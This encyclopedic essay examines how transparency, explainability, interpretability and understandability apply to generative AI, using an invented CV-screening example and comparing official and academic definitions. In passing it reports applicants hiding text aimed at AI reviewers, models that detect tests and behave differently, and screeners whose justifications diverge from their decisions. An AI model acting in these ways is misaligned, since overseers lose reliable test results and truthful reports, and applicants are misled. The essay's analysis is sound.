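# Transparency and Explainability in Generative AI: Disclosure, Interpretability and Understandability

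## The questions people ask about an AI system

In the ethics and law of artificial intelligence (AI), transparency means making information about an AI system and its outputs available to people in a form they can use. Laws, company policies and codes of ethics all call for transparency, but the term can mean a statement that AI is involved, published facts about a model, a view of what happens inside it, or a reason for a particular output. Most of these are harder to provide for generative AI, which produces text or images.

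Suppose a company receives several hundred applications for a job. It has built its screening tool on a large language model (a generative model that works with text) rented from an AI developer. In EU law, a provider develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer uses a system professionally. The developer is therefore the model's provider, and the company is both the provider and the deployer of the screening tool, because it built the tool for its own use. The model scores each application out of 100. A recruiter interviews the top five applicants, and the model drafts rejection emails to everyone else, which go out under the recruiter's name. One rejected applicant opens the company's website chatbot, which runs on the same model, and starts asking questions.

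The case is invented but ordinary. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, based its *Recruitment rewired* (2026) on voluntary conversations with more than 30 employers, not an audit. It concluded that many of those who automate recruitment probably let software make decisions without meaningful human involvement, and that employers must do better at telling candidates about this. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, surveyed 2,832 job seekers in five countries. At least four in five had been rejected in the past year without speaking to anyone at the hiring company, according to Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026).

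### Four questions and a condition

The applicant will probably want to know first whether AI is involved. The model scored the application, drafted the email and generates the chatbot's replies, and a company could disclose one of these uses but not the others. The applicant needs the simplest form of disclosure, which can be a notice that people are dealing with AI, a label showing that AI made a piece of content, or a mark that records the same fact in a form software can read. In the Greenhouse survey, advance notice was the most popular legal requirement for AI interviews, with 55 per cent in favour.

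The question "What is this system, and how was it tested?" also calls for disclosure, but through published documentation of training data, tests, limits and intended uses. The applicant has to ask two organisations, because a model and a system are different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. The developer can publish how it trained and tested the model, but only the company knows which instructions, scoring criteria and cut-off it added.

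An auditor who suspects that foreign-sounding names lower the score might ask what happened inside the system, though few applicants would phrase the question that way. Answering it requires interpretability, the degree to which a person can follow how a model's internal workings produce its output.

An applicant who asks "Why did I get this result?" is asking for explainability, the capacity to give a person an account of why a system produced a result, whether or not anyone can follow its internals. Official and technical sources disagree about the meanings of explainability and interpretability, and many treat them as the same thing. The applicant's case shows why they should be kept separate. Müller (2025) points out in *Deep opacity in AI* that someone who asks "why?" about a rejection wants a justification as well as a cause. If engineers handed over every calculation that led from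 the CV to a score of 61, the applicant would have the cause but still might not know whether the company had a good ground for the rejection. The company could also write, without looking inside the model, that the job requires a forklift licence and the CV lists none. The applicant could check and dispute that reason, whatever their legal rights. But the missing licence may have had nothing to do with the score, in which case the explanation would lack faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produced the output.

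Applicants must be able to understand each of these answers and act on it. This property, understandability, depends on the audience as much as on the information. In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, Demichelis (2024) imagines looking up neuron 456 in a network and finding 0.42, an accurate number that nobody can use. Demichelis adds that an explanation fit for a scientist may not suit a literary scholar. Simpler answers can fail in the same way. If a company discloses its use of AI in the fourteenth paragraph of its terms of use, most applicants will never learn of it.

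### How a generative model works

*From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) defines a generative model as a machine-learning system that produces complex outputs by sampling from a distribution learned from training data. For a language model, the distribution describes how likely each piece of text is to come next.

The model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. During training, software runs text through the network, compares the network's prediction of the next piece with the piece that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It does this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers then train the model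 further so that it follows instructions and gives the kind of response that human raters prefer. The result is a very large collection of numbers, in which no programmer has written a rule about forklift licences or gaps in employment.

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and turns into the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model converts each token into a longer list of numbers that stands for its possible meanings, then adjusts that list based on the surrounding text. If "baseball" came earlier, "bat" loses its association with animals. The model then assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one of them, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token.

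Developers can tune the sampling step, in which the next token is drawn. Suppose a rejection email so far reads "We regret that we cannot", and only three tokens have a real chance of coming next: "offer" at 60 per cent, "progress" at 30 and "take" at 10. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. The software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so they add up to 100 per cent. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, "offer" rises to about 78 per cent and "take" falls to about 2. At 2, "offer" falls to about 47 per cent and "take" rises to about 19.

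Many current models also write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. They generate this text token by token as well. The applicant's score of "61" is also text, which the model produced in the same way as the email.

### Why a classifier is easier to account for

A classifier, such as a spam filter, takes an input and returns one of a few labels, or a probability for each. Because the output is a definite result, it can be explained with a standard method called counterfactual explanation, which looks for a change to the input that would change the result. For example, a classifier that screens job applications might have returned "interview" instead of "reject" if the applicant had a forklift licence. An open-ended email written by a generative model has no single result to change. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026)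 proposes a method that chooses a characteristic of the text, such as whether some of it is fabricated, detects it with a classifier, and then looks for what in the prompt caused it. The method explains only the characteristic someone has chosen to examine.

The maker of a spam filter can publish one error rate that covers most of what matters. No single figure can do this for a language model, because the same model may be used both to rank job applications and to answer customers. Even within recruitment, the results depend heavily on how the model is set up. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four language models on 210 CVs for 14 jobs and asked for the judgement in six different forms. Numerical scores generally tracked differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail verdicts did. When the models compared two CVs, the order of presentation affected which one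 they picked. An applicant could not learn about these effects from the developer's general test results.

Random sampling can also affect who is shortlisted. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, ran 572 CVs through the same screening prompt seven times, changing nothing between runs. In each pool of 41 to 65 candidates, they took the five with the best average scores as the reference shortlist and measured what share of them dropped out of the top five in each run. The average was 18 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 30 per cent with GPT-6 Luna. With two models that generate no text and return only probabilities for fixed answers, the averages were 3 per cent and zero. Part of the gap comes from ties at the cut-off, because the generative models scored more coarsely. Individual scores typically moved by only about 1.4 points out of 100 with GPT-6.1 Sol,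 so a very weak application would probably fail every time. But for an applicant near the cut-off, an honest answer to "why me?" has to include chance. The company could not reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, because OpenAI's interface accepts only the default setting when these models reason before answering. *Who is Responsible?* (2025) notes that explanations also become hard to reproduce when identical prompts give different outputs.

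Unlike a spam filter, a chatbot can discuss its own decisions fluently and at any length, which is perhaps the most misleading difference between them. When the applicant asks why the application failed, the chatbot generates a likely-sounding reply by the same process that produces all its other text. Unless the company has given it a record of the ranking, it has no information about that ranking to draw on. A reason produced together with the decision can also be unreliable. Roy and colleagues found that their AI screeners' decisions often diverged from the accompanying justifications. They checked only whether the decision, the stated reasons and the CV were consistent, so a justification could pass that check and still misrepresent how the model reached its decision.

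### Three sources of opacity, and what each one needs

Opacity is the lack of any of the things the applicant asked for. In a 2016 article, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity that earlier writers had tended to confuse: secrecy, the audience's lack of expertise, and the scale and complexity of the system. Danaher (2016), in *What's happening inside the black box?*, admits to having confused them too and discusses possible remedies for each. The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one source does little about the others.

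Companies deliberately keep their methods secret from competitors and from the people they assess, who might otherwise game the system. The worry about gaming has some basis. In the Greenhouse survey, 62 per cent of American respondents had tried some tactic to get past screening software; of those, 40 per cent had added skills or keywords they did not have, and a third had inserted hidden text aimed at an AI reviewer. That is a reason to keep the exact criteria from applicants, but hardly from an inspector. Danaher suggests having auditors examine such systems on the public's behalf, roughly as regulators do with medicines.

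The remedy for secrecy is disclosure, to the public or at least to somebody, and it can be enough when the system is simple. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) cites COMPAS, a statistical tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker treats the method as a trade secret, but any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if given access. Rost argues that disclosure achieves much less with the most advanced models, some of which detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so published test results may not describe their behaviour in use. Rost presents this pattern as a hypothesis, based on six cases and one person's ratings.

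Opacity caused by lack of expertise would remain even if every company published everything. The applicant could download the screening tool's code and still not understand it. The remedy is teaching or translation. Danaher mentions programming lessons in schools and Burrell's idea of specialist journalists who explain technical matters to the public. Teaching is too slow to help somebody who was turned down this week, but the company could set out its scoring criteria in ordinary language now. Müller stresses that this kind of opacity varies from person to person. The recruiter who signs the rejection emails may understand the model no better than the applicant does.

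Scale keeps even experts from understanding a model, so neither disclosure nor education solves the problem. *Data over dialogue* (2025) quotes Burrell's description of a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". The developer of a language model can read every weight and repeat every multiplication, but cannot say what most of the weights are for, because an automatic process set billions of them and nobody chose any of them for a reason.

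Interpretability research tries to work out what the parts of a network do. Keller and Eisenmann report real progress, including individual units that respond to specific concepts and circuits that carry out reasoning in several steps, but they judge the field to be still far from understanding everything these models do. Müller goes further and argues that some opacity may be impossible for any analyst to remove. In 2016 Danaher saw only one solution, which was to redesign systems so that they do not depend on opaque mechanisms. The company in the example could partly do this by using the language model only to extract licences and years of experience from each CV, then ranking applicants with a short formula that anyone can check by hand. The extraction step would still be opaque, but applicants could check its output and point out mistakes.

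## How official and technical sources define the terms

If the company in the recruitment example promised applicants an "interpretable" screening tool, what it had to provide would depend on the definition it used. Under the US standards agency's definition, it could keep that promise by sending each applicant a note explaining what a score such as 61 meant and why the tool gave it. Many machine-learning researchers would not accept that note, because it would not help anyone follow the model's workings.

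The word "transparency" is similarly ambiguous. Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, list seven meanings, from telling consumers how a company collects their data to publishing enough detail for others to reproduce a system's performance. They argue that policymakers make vague demands for transparency, and that engineers respond with tools that may not address the policymakers' concerns.

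### NIST's "what", "how" and "why"

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes an AI Risk Management Framework for organisations that build or use AI. One chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), treats transparency, explainability and interpretability as distinct characteristics. NIST defines transparency as the extent to which people who interact with a system can get information about it and its outputs, whether or not they know they are dealing with AI. This information can range from design decisions and training data to who decided to deploy the system. NIST defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as "the meaning of AI systems' output" in light of the system's intended purpose.

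According to NIST, transparency can answer "what happened" in the system, explainability "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability "why" it made the decision and what that means for the user. Where explainability is poor, NIST recommends describing how the system functions in terms that suit the user's role, knowledge and skill. Where interpretability is poor, it recommends telling people why the system made a particular prediction or recommendation, which most machine-learning researchers would call an explanation.

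*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, by NIST researchers (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), defines an explanation as evidence, support or reasoning about a system's output or process. This definition covers both the "how" and the "why" that NIST's 2023 framework separates.

On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the SI (super intelligence) Risk Management Framework 2.0, the successor to its 2023 framework, and asked for public comment. The 2023 definitions remain NIST's most recent settled ones until it adopts a final version.

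### Definitions from international bodies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a basic AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, in 2022. It defines transparency as the property that "appropriate information about the system is communicated to relevant stakeholders". The basic definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requires only that information be available. A technical report on a website that the relevant stakeholders have never heard of might therefore meet NIST's definition but not the ISO/IEC one.

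In September 2025 ISO and IEC published a fuller treatment, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (TS 6254). In the March 2025 draft, whose wording may differ from the final text, they define explainability as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". Because this definition requires the audience to comprehend the reasons, a system can be explainable to its engineers but not to the people it assesses.

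The draft also separates two meanings of "black box". A closed box is a system that lets outsiders obtain only its outputs. An opaque box does not hold its criteria and decision process in an intelligible form. Opening a closed box may reveal an opaque one because, according to a note in the draft, millions of parameters are not usually an intelligible form.

ISO and IEC also distinguish a rationale, which identifies what affected a decision, from a justification, which gives grounds that would be enough to reach the decision, without any assumption about what affected it. The company's letter to the rejected applicant gives a rationale if the missing forklift licence lowered the applicant's score, but only a justification if the company picked the licence because it sounded like a respectable reason. ISO and IEC count either one as an explanation once it is expressed in a way that people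 can understand, so an explanation in their sense need not be faithful.

Their measure of "behavioural accuracy" does not guarantee faithfulness either. It compares the outcomes an explanation leads to with the decisions the system makes. Suppose the tool rejects everyone with an employment gap, and those people happen to be exactly the ones without a forklift licence. The explanation "no licence" would predict every decision correctly but be wrong about the cause.

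The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) takes a different approach in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which it last revised in May 2024. Principle 1.3, "Transparency and explainability", defines neither word. It asks those who build or operate AI systems to provide several kinds of information:

- what the systems can and cannot do, in general terms;
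- that people are interacting with AI, including at work;
- what data, factors, processes or logic led to an output, in plain language;
- whatever people need in order to challenge an output that harms them.

The condition "where feasible and useful" applies only to the information about what led to an output. The clause on that information joins its items with "and/or", so a list of factors might satisfy it without any explanation of the mechanism.

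Two other documents group the ideas differently. In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI placed traceability, explainability and communication under transparency. Communication included the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation describes explainability as making the outcomes of AI systems intelligible. The term also covers the understandability of the inputs, outputs and workings of each part of the algorithm.

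### Machine-learning usage since Lipton

The standard reference in machine learning is *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), which observes that researchers often called their models interpretable without defining the word. Lipton's reading of the literature suggested that the term was ill-defined, rather than that researchers shared an unwritten definition. The paper sorts their ideas of interpretability into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else people can learn from the model. Lipton's "transparency" has three levels and is much narrower than the official uses of the word, close to what later authors call interpretability.

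Simulatability applies to the model as a whole. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and, in a reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. What counts as reasonable is subjective, though Lipton argues that limited human capacity confines the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude. Simulatability depends on a model's size as well as its type. A linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, may with enough inputs be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A large decision tree may be impossible to understand as a whole even though each prediction follows one short path through it.

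A large language model far exceeds any such limit. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, according to *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026). Producing a single token takes roughly one multiplication per parameter, so a person doing one multiplication a second, without sleeping, would need about 5,500 years to produce one token.

Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation in a model to have an intuitive meaning. For example, a branch of a decision tree might stand for all patients whose diastolic blood pressure is over 150. Lipton warns that such meanings can be fragile. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Someone who saw a positive weight on its own might conclude that vaccines cause flu, when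 the likely reason is that vulnerable people both get vaccinated and fall ill more often.

Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will arrive at a unique solution, even on unseen data, but they had no such guarantee for deep neural networks when Lipton wrote. Lipton adds that humans have none of these three kinds of transparency.

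Later papers kept these labels but sometimes changed their meanings. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a widely used survey, orders the levels so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses all three levels, but applies "algorithmic transparency" to models whose mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. A language model with published weights lacks algorithmic transparency under Lipton's definition, which concerns guarantees about training, but arguably has it under the 2026 definition, since anyone with enough hardware can inspect and repeat every step.

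The 2019 survey also helped to spread a distinction that *NEWRON* (2021) summarises. Interpretability is a passive feature of a model, while explainability is an active one that covers everything people do to detail the model's inner workings. Hohensinner and colleagues apply the same distinction to language models. They define interpretability as the extent to which people can directly understand a model's structure, parameters and mechanisms, and explainability as a process, often post hoc, that produces reasons people can understand. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes much the same distinction when she argues against explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions.

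Even so, *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) reports that some researchers distinguish the terms and others use them interchangeably. Traditionally, according to the paper, a model counted as interpretable if people could follow how it worked "without additional post-processing". The paper also follows current practice in using "mechanistic interpretability" for research that reconstructs the workings of large language models, which were not designed to be readable. That research requires a great deal of additional processing, which conflicts with the traditional definition unless interpretability is a matter of degree. Tools can then make an opaque model easier to follow without making it simple.

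### Understandability, and the definitions side by side

Sources define "understandability" differently. Lipton found that some authors used it as a synonym for interpretability, to mean that people can grasp how a model works. In healthcare, *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) distinguishes the two terms, using definitions from earlier work by Combi and colleagues. It defines interpretability as the degree to which a user can intuit the cause of a decision, and understandability as the degree to which a user can ascertain how the system works.

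Their example is a tool that estimates an intensive-care patient's risk of death from vital signs and clinical notes. Interpretability, in their sense, lets the doctor see which of the patient's characteristics drove the estimate, and understandability lets the doctor see how the system combines the vital signs with the notes. Documents on the model's architecture and training count towards understandability, although most patients would find them hard to follow. Phillips and colleagues call an explanation "meaningful" if its intended recipient understands it, so whether an explanation is meaningful depends on the audience.

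| Source | Transparency | Explainability | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2023 | Availability of information about a system and its outputs ("what happened") | Representation of the system's mechanisms ("how") | Meaning of an output, given the system's purpose ("why") |
| ISO/IEC, 22989 and draft TS 6254 | Communication of appropriate information to stakeholders | Property that lets a given audience comprehend the reasons for behaviour | "Intrinsic" form only: the model holds its criteria and decision process intelligibly |
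| OECD, principle 1.3, revised 2024 | No definition; joint heading with explainability | No definition; asks for plain information on what led to an output | Not mentioned |
| EU expert group, 2019 | Heading for traceability, explainability and communication | Ability to explain technical processes and related human decisions | No separate definition |
| UNESCO, 2021 | Informing people about AI-based decisions and the systems behind them | Making outcomes intelligible, along with the parts that produce them | No separate definition |
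| Lipton, 2016 | Understanding how the model works | Post-hoc explanation: what else the model can tell people | Broad, ill-defined term for both |
| Hohensinner and colleagues, 2026 | Disclosed parameters and observable features | Process of producing understandable reasons | Extent to which people can directly understand the internals |
| Bakumenko and colleagues, 2025 | Interpretability and understandability together | Combination of interpretability, understandability, usability and usefulness | Degree to which a user can intuit the cause of a decision |

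The applicant's question, "Why did I get this result?", concerns interpretability according to NIST and Bakumenko et al., but explainability according to Hohensinner et al. The sources disagree even more over an auditor's question about how the model works. NIST would classify it under explainability, Hohensinner et al. under interpretability, Lipton under transparency, and Bakumenko et al. under understandability.

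Using "interpretability" for a model's workings and "explainability" for the account a person receives follows the newer technical surveys and matches the name of the research field that studies those workings. The drawback for readers who move from that literature to NIST's framework is that the framework nearly swaps the two meanings.

### Cases in which the properties come apart

The choice of words matters because a system can have one of these properties and lack another, as in each case below.

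| Case | Present | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| A developer publishes weights that nobody can read | Disclosure | Interpretability |
| A company keeps a short list of scoring rules secret | Interpretability, for insiders | Disclosure |
| A chatbot gives a fluent reason, but its internals are unknown | Explainability | Interpretability; faithfulness is uncertain |
| Researchers draw a circuit diagram that only specialists can follow | Interpretability | Understandability, for everyone else |
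| A company gives a simple but false explanation | Understandability | Faithfulness |
| A letter gives the true reason and never mentions AI | Explainability and faithfulness | Notice |

Access to a model's weights does little by itself to make the model understandable. Hohensinner and colleagues call a model transparent when its developer discloses the architecture and parameters, but they also accept that language models with rapidly growing parameter counts are not inherently interpretable. Kimi K2, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a trillion parameters and is, in ISO/IEC terms, an open box that is still opaque to researchers.

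Conversely, a method can be easy to understand but undisclosed. Suppose the company replaces the language model with secret rules that award 40 points for a forklift licence and 5 points for each year of experience, up to eight years. It interviews everyone who scores at least 60. A recruiter with the rules can work out any score in seconds, so the method meets Lipton's test of simulatability. An applicant with the licence and three years' experience scores 55 and is rejected, but cannot find out that one more year would have been enough.

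The chatbot is explainable because it can always produce an account. But Atakishiyev and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether language models' outputs are faithful to the reasoning the models show users. Lipton points out that people similarly explain their decisions in words, though those explanations are unlikely to reveal how their brains made the decisions.

A circuit diagram shows which internal parts of a network pass information to which others on the way to an output. An accurate diagram could help an auditor find out whether foreign-sounding names lower an applicant's score, but it would probably mean nothing to the applicant. Phillips and colleagues accept that a detailed explanation can be accurate but of little use to some audiences.

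A simple explanation can be accurate. The explanation "Your experience was too short", given to a rejected job applicant, may leave out most of the calculation and still identify what mattered, but it is false if experience played no part. Phillips and colleagues keep accuracy as a separate principle because otherwise any explanation that its audience understood would be enough. They also separate the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. A company might be right to reject an applicant who cannot do the job and still give a reason that had nothing to do with the score.

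Even if the last letter were clear, true and useful, the applicant might still assume that a recruiter had read the CV, and so have little reason to suspect that software had misread it. The OECD's principle covers this case because it lists awareness of AI separately from information about what led to an output.

One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that one property guarantees another, so the counterexamples in the table refute several tempting inferences, such as the one from "the weights are public" to "people can see how it works". The table does not cover every pair, and some pairs are closely connected. Faithfulness is a property of explanations, so it requires an explanation. Someone who can follow a model from input to output can usually also say what caused the output, although, as Müller's point about justification shows, the cause may not be the kind of reason the applicant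 wanted.

The cases also do not settle how far the properties help one another. NIST describes transparency, explainability and interpretability as distinct characteristics "that support each other". Hohensinner and colleagues observe that researchers who can run a model on their own machines can study its parameters in depth, so disclosure makes interpretability research easier. Conversely, Mei and colleagues argue that developers may need explainability and interpretability techniques before they can publish an honest description of a system, because even experts often do not know exactly how it turns inputs into outputs.

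### The case for using the words interchangeably

Some researchers and standards writers see no need to separate the terms strictly. ISO and IEC say that people discuss the same methods under the names "explainability", "interpretability" and sometimes "transparency", and that regulatory requirements may use any of these terms. An organisation has to comply whichever term the regulator chose. The draft of TS 6254 therefore uses "explainability" as an umbrella term and lists methods that could help in each case.

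Lipton calls the division between transparency and post-hoc explanation useful but not absolute, since some post-hoc techniques try to work out what particular parameters do. With a very simple model, there may be no difference between the two. The company's points formula, for example, shows how the method works and, once somebody fills in the applicant's details, why the applicant failed.

NIST's usage is another argument for using one broad word. People who learn that interpretability differs from explainability, but not whose definitions apply, may get the distinction backwards, and a single word would at least prevent that.

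These are good reasons not to rely on the labels alone, but merging the ideas behind them would cause problems. Suppose the recruiting company's contract with its AI developer requires a model that is "explainable or interpretable". The developer could meet the requirement with a chatbot that writes a paragraph about each rejection. An auditor who wanted to know how the model treats foreign-sounding names could read those paragraphs and still not see the mechanism. Mei and colleagues warn that explanations with no causal basis could persuade critics to trust a system that does not deserve it. Lipton, discussing the legal right to an explanation, similarly asked how anyone could prove an explanation "correct and not merely appeasing".

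The properties also need different tests. An inspector can check disclosure by looking for the document. To test faithfulness, Bakumenko and colleagues suggest removing the features listed as important in an explanation and seeing whether the prediction changes substantially. To test understandability, somebody has to find out what the intended readers understood. The applicant would learn very little from a certificate that called the screening tool "explainable" without naming the test.

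ISO and IEC can use an umbrella term because they also define narrower ones, including intrinsic interpretability, rationale and justification. The company's contract could be equally specific, whatever terms it used, if it required access to the weights, a tested account of how the model works, or a true reason for each rejection in language that applicants understand.

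## Why transparency is owed, and to whom

A contract can require an AI developer to give a recruiting company the model's weights or the true reasons for each rejection, but it does not settle what the company owes the applicants, who are not parties to it. Jongepier and Keymolen observe in *Explanation and agency* that much of the research on explainable AI is about what explanations are and how to build them into systems, while much less is about why decisions should be explainable at all. Philosophers have given several answers to that question, which support different kinds of transparency.

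### A principle, or a means to other ends?

In *The Ethics of Information Transparency* (2009), the philosophers Matteo Turilli and Luciano Floridi argued that transparency is a condition that can enable or impair ethical principles, rather than an ethical principle itself. For example, information about the risks of an operation enables informed consent, but a hospital impairs a patient's privacy if it gives information about their illness to the wrong person. Disclosure can also do harm when the information is false, or when there is too little or too much of it.

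On this view, nobody can say whether more transparency would be an improvement without saying what the information is for. If the company published every applicant's CV and score, its recruitment would be unusually open but plainly worse, because applicants would lose their privacy. Anyone who values transparency for its own sake would have to find some good in the publication itself, even if the loss of privacy outweighed it. But any good it does seems to come from serving other purposes, such as letting outsiders look for bias, and the company could serve that purpose by showing the data to an auditor.

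Transparency can also be a means to something other than better results. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, reviews several arguments that people should be able to influence decisions about themselves even if their influence would not change the outcomes. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, suggest that when a hospital refuses to treat a patient, giving reasons can be a way of respecting that patient even if nothing else changes. The company could not answer either argument by showing that its screening tool is accurate.

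Ten years after his paper with Turilli, Floridi did propose a principle in this area. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Josh Cowls (2019) compared published sets of AI principles and found that most of their content fitted the four principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice. They added a fifth, explicability, which has two parts. *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (Cheon, 2025) reports that intelligibility answers "How does it work?" and accountability answers "Who is responsible for the way it works?" Intelligibility includes interpretability, explainability and understandability. Accountability is separate, because the company can name the manager who approved the tool without anyone knowing how the model works.

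The principle fits the earlier paper better than it first seems to, because Floridi and Cowls treat explicability as making the other four principles workable. For example, people cannot sensibly choose whether to hand a decision to an AI system unless they know how it would act in their place.

Cheon objects that Floridi and Cowls never say whether the principle is an absolute requirement or only a recommendation. Cheon proposes a prima facie duty, which holds unless another duty outweighs it. The duty would apply only to morally significant uses, chiefly those that assess people in ways that affect their lives. A hospital might justifiably prefer an accurate but opaque diagnostic system to a less accurate one that doctors can follow. An emergency service might have no time for explanations. In recruitment, a very detailed explanation could reveal private information about applicants.

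Cheon also suggests that less explicability might sometimes promote fairness, because simple models can rely on variables that stand in for race or gender. That example is less convincing, because hiding such a variable leaves the discrimination in place and removes one way to discover it.

A prima facie duty of transparency means that whoever wants to withhold information must justify doing so. Cheon adds that a trade-off is legitimate only if the people it affects accept it, and applicants cannot accept a trade-off they have never heard of. Privacy or speed might therefore justify the company in not explaining each score, but would hardly justify it in not telling applicants that software does the scoring.

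### Who owes it to whom

Cheon distinguishes five roles. In the recruitment example, the AI developer builds the model, the recruiter uses it to make decisions, the company's management chose to adopt it, the applicant receives the decision, and a regulator oversees them all. Developers, here including the company that built the screening tool, bear the duty most directly because only they can make the system explicable. Managers must demand this of developers, and regulators must make sure it happens.

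Philosophers disagree more about who should receive the explanation. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argued that explicability exists to preserve meaningful human control, meaning the ability to accept, disregard, challenge or overrule an algorithm's decision. On this view, the explanation should go to the person using the algorithm. A loan applicant who learns that the bank objected to a high debt-to-income ratio probably cannot tell whether the objection was reasonable, and has no control over the output.

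Cheon replies that explanations have two purposes, control and warranted trust. People subject to a decision need grounds for thinking that the system deserves their trust. An explanation can help provide these grounds even though the applicant may also need advice or background knowledge to judge the decision, because advice is of little use without an explanation to get advice about. Cheon concludes that the company owes explanations to recruiters so that they can decide for themselves, and to applicants so that any trust they have is justified.

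### What each ground calls for

The table adds other reasons for transparency to Cheon's two purposes and shows which information each one supports. Understandability applies to all of them, since information cannot serve its purpose if the recipient cannot use it.

| Ground | Owed chiefly to | What it supports | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding deception | Anyone who deals with the system or its output | Notices and labels; faithfulness in any reason given | Nothing further |
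| The decision-maker's autonomy | The recruiter | Documentation of limits; explanations of particular outputs | Time and authority to overrule the tool |
| Planning and self-advocacy | The applicant | Criteria published in advance; explanations of results | A realistic chance to act on them |
| Accountability | Regulators and auditors | Documentation, records and a responsible name; interpretability for tracing faults | Power to impose changes |
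| Contesting a decision | The applicant | Disclosure of the data used; a faithful explanation | Someone who can change the result |
| Warranted trust | Applicants, often through independent examiners | Test results that outsiders can check | Honest and competent institutions |

The rejection email gives the name of a recruiter who never read the application, so the applicant could easily believe that a person considered the CV. One sentence saying that software scored the application would correct that belief, but no amount of detail about forklift licences would. Avoiding deception therefore requires telling applicants that software was used, not explaining how it reached its score.

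In the 2002 Reith Lectures on trust, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that openness ends secrecy but may do nothing to prevent deception, which damages trust more. A company that keeps its scoring criteria private, and says so, deceives nobody. But any reason it does give an applicant must be honest. If it blames a missing licence that made no difference to the decision, it has misled the applicant.

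Autonomy matters for the person making a decision as well as the person subject to it. Cheon describes a doctor whose software reports skin cancer without explanation. Even if the software is more accurate than the doctor, the doctor has no basis for deciding when to rely on it and must still answer to the patient for the result. A recruiter who sees only a column of scores is in the same position. The recruiter can learn from documentation where the tool tends to fail, and can use an explanation of a particular score to assess that candidate.

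*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2021) gives the fullest account of why transparency is owed to the applicant. Vredenburgh holds that a right exists when people need it to protect an important interest from a serious threat, and when the protection is not too burdensome. The interest here is informed self-advocacy, which means being able to plan around the rules that govern one's life and to defend oneself under them. This interest matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot freely leave. Most people have to look for work, and an applicant who dislikes automated screening may find that other employers use it too.

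Vredenburgh argues for two kinds of rule-based explanation: normative explanations of what justifies the rules, and causal explanations of how the rules led to a result. The applicant could use them before applying, perhaps to decide to take a forklift course, or afterwards, to get a mistake corrected. The points formula from the earlier example suits this account well because applicants who know it can work out what they lack. A language model is a harder case because the company can publish the criteria it wrote into the prompt, but these are instructions to the model and may not describe how it arrived at a score.

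Accountability mainly requires records and names, which can often go to a regulator rather than the public. Interpretability helps when someone has to find out why a fault occurred and prevent it from recurring, but it is not always necessary. Buijsman gives the example of Tesla's driving software, which mistook a full moon for an orange traffic light. People could guess the cause from the moon's shape and colour without examining the network. Subtler mistakes are harder to diagnose from outputs alone.

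To contest a decision, a person may need either data or reasons, depending on what went wrong. If the software missed a licence that was on the CV, the applicant only needs to see the extracted data. If the company counted three years of part-time work as one, the facts are correct and the dispute is about the reasoning. Buijsman sees no good alternative to explanation in the second kind of case. Kolářová and Schmude (2026) likewise argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that contestation requires transparency about the rationale for a decision as well as about the system. A false explanation would be worse than none here, because the applicant could win the argument about part-time work and still have the same score for some other reason.

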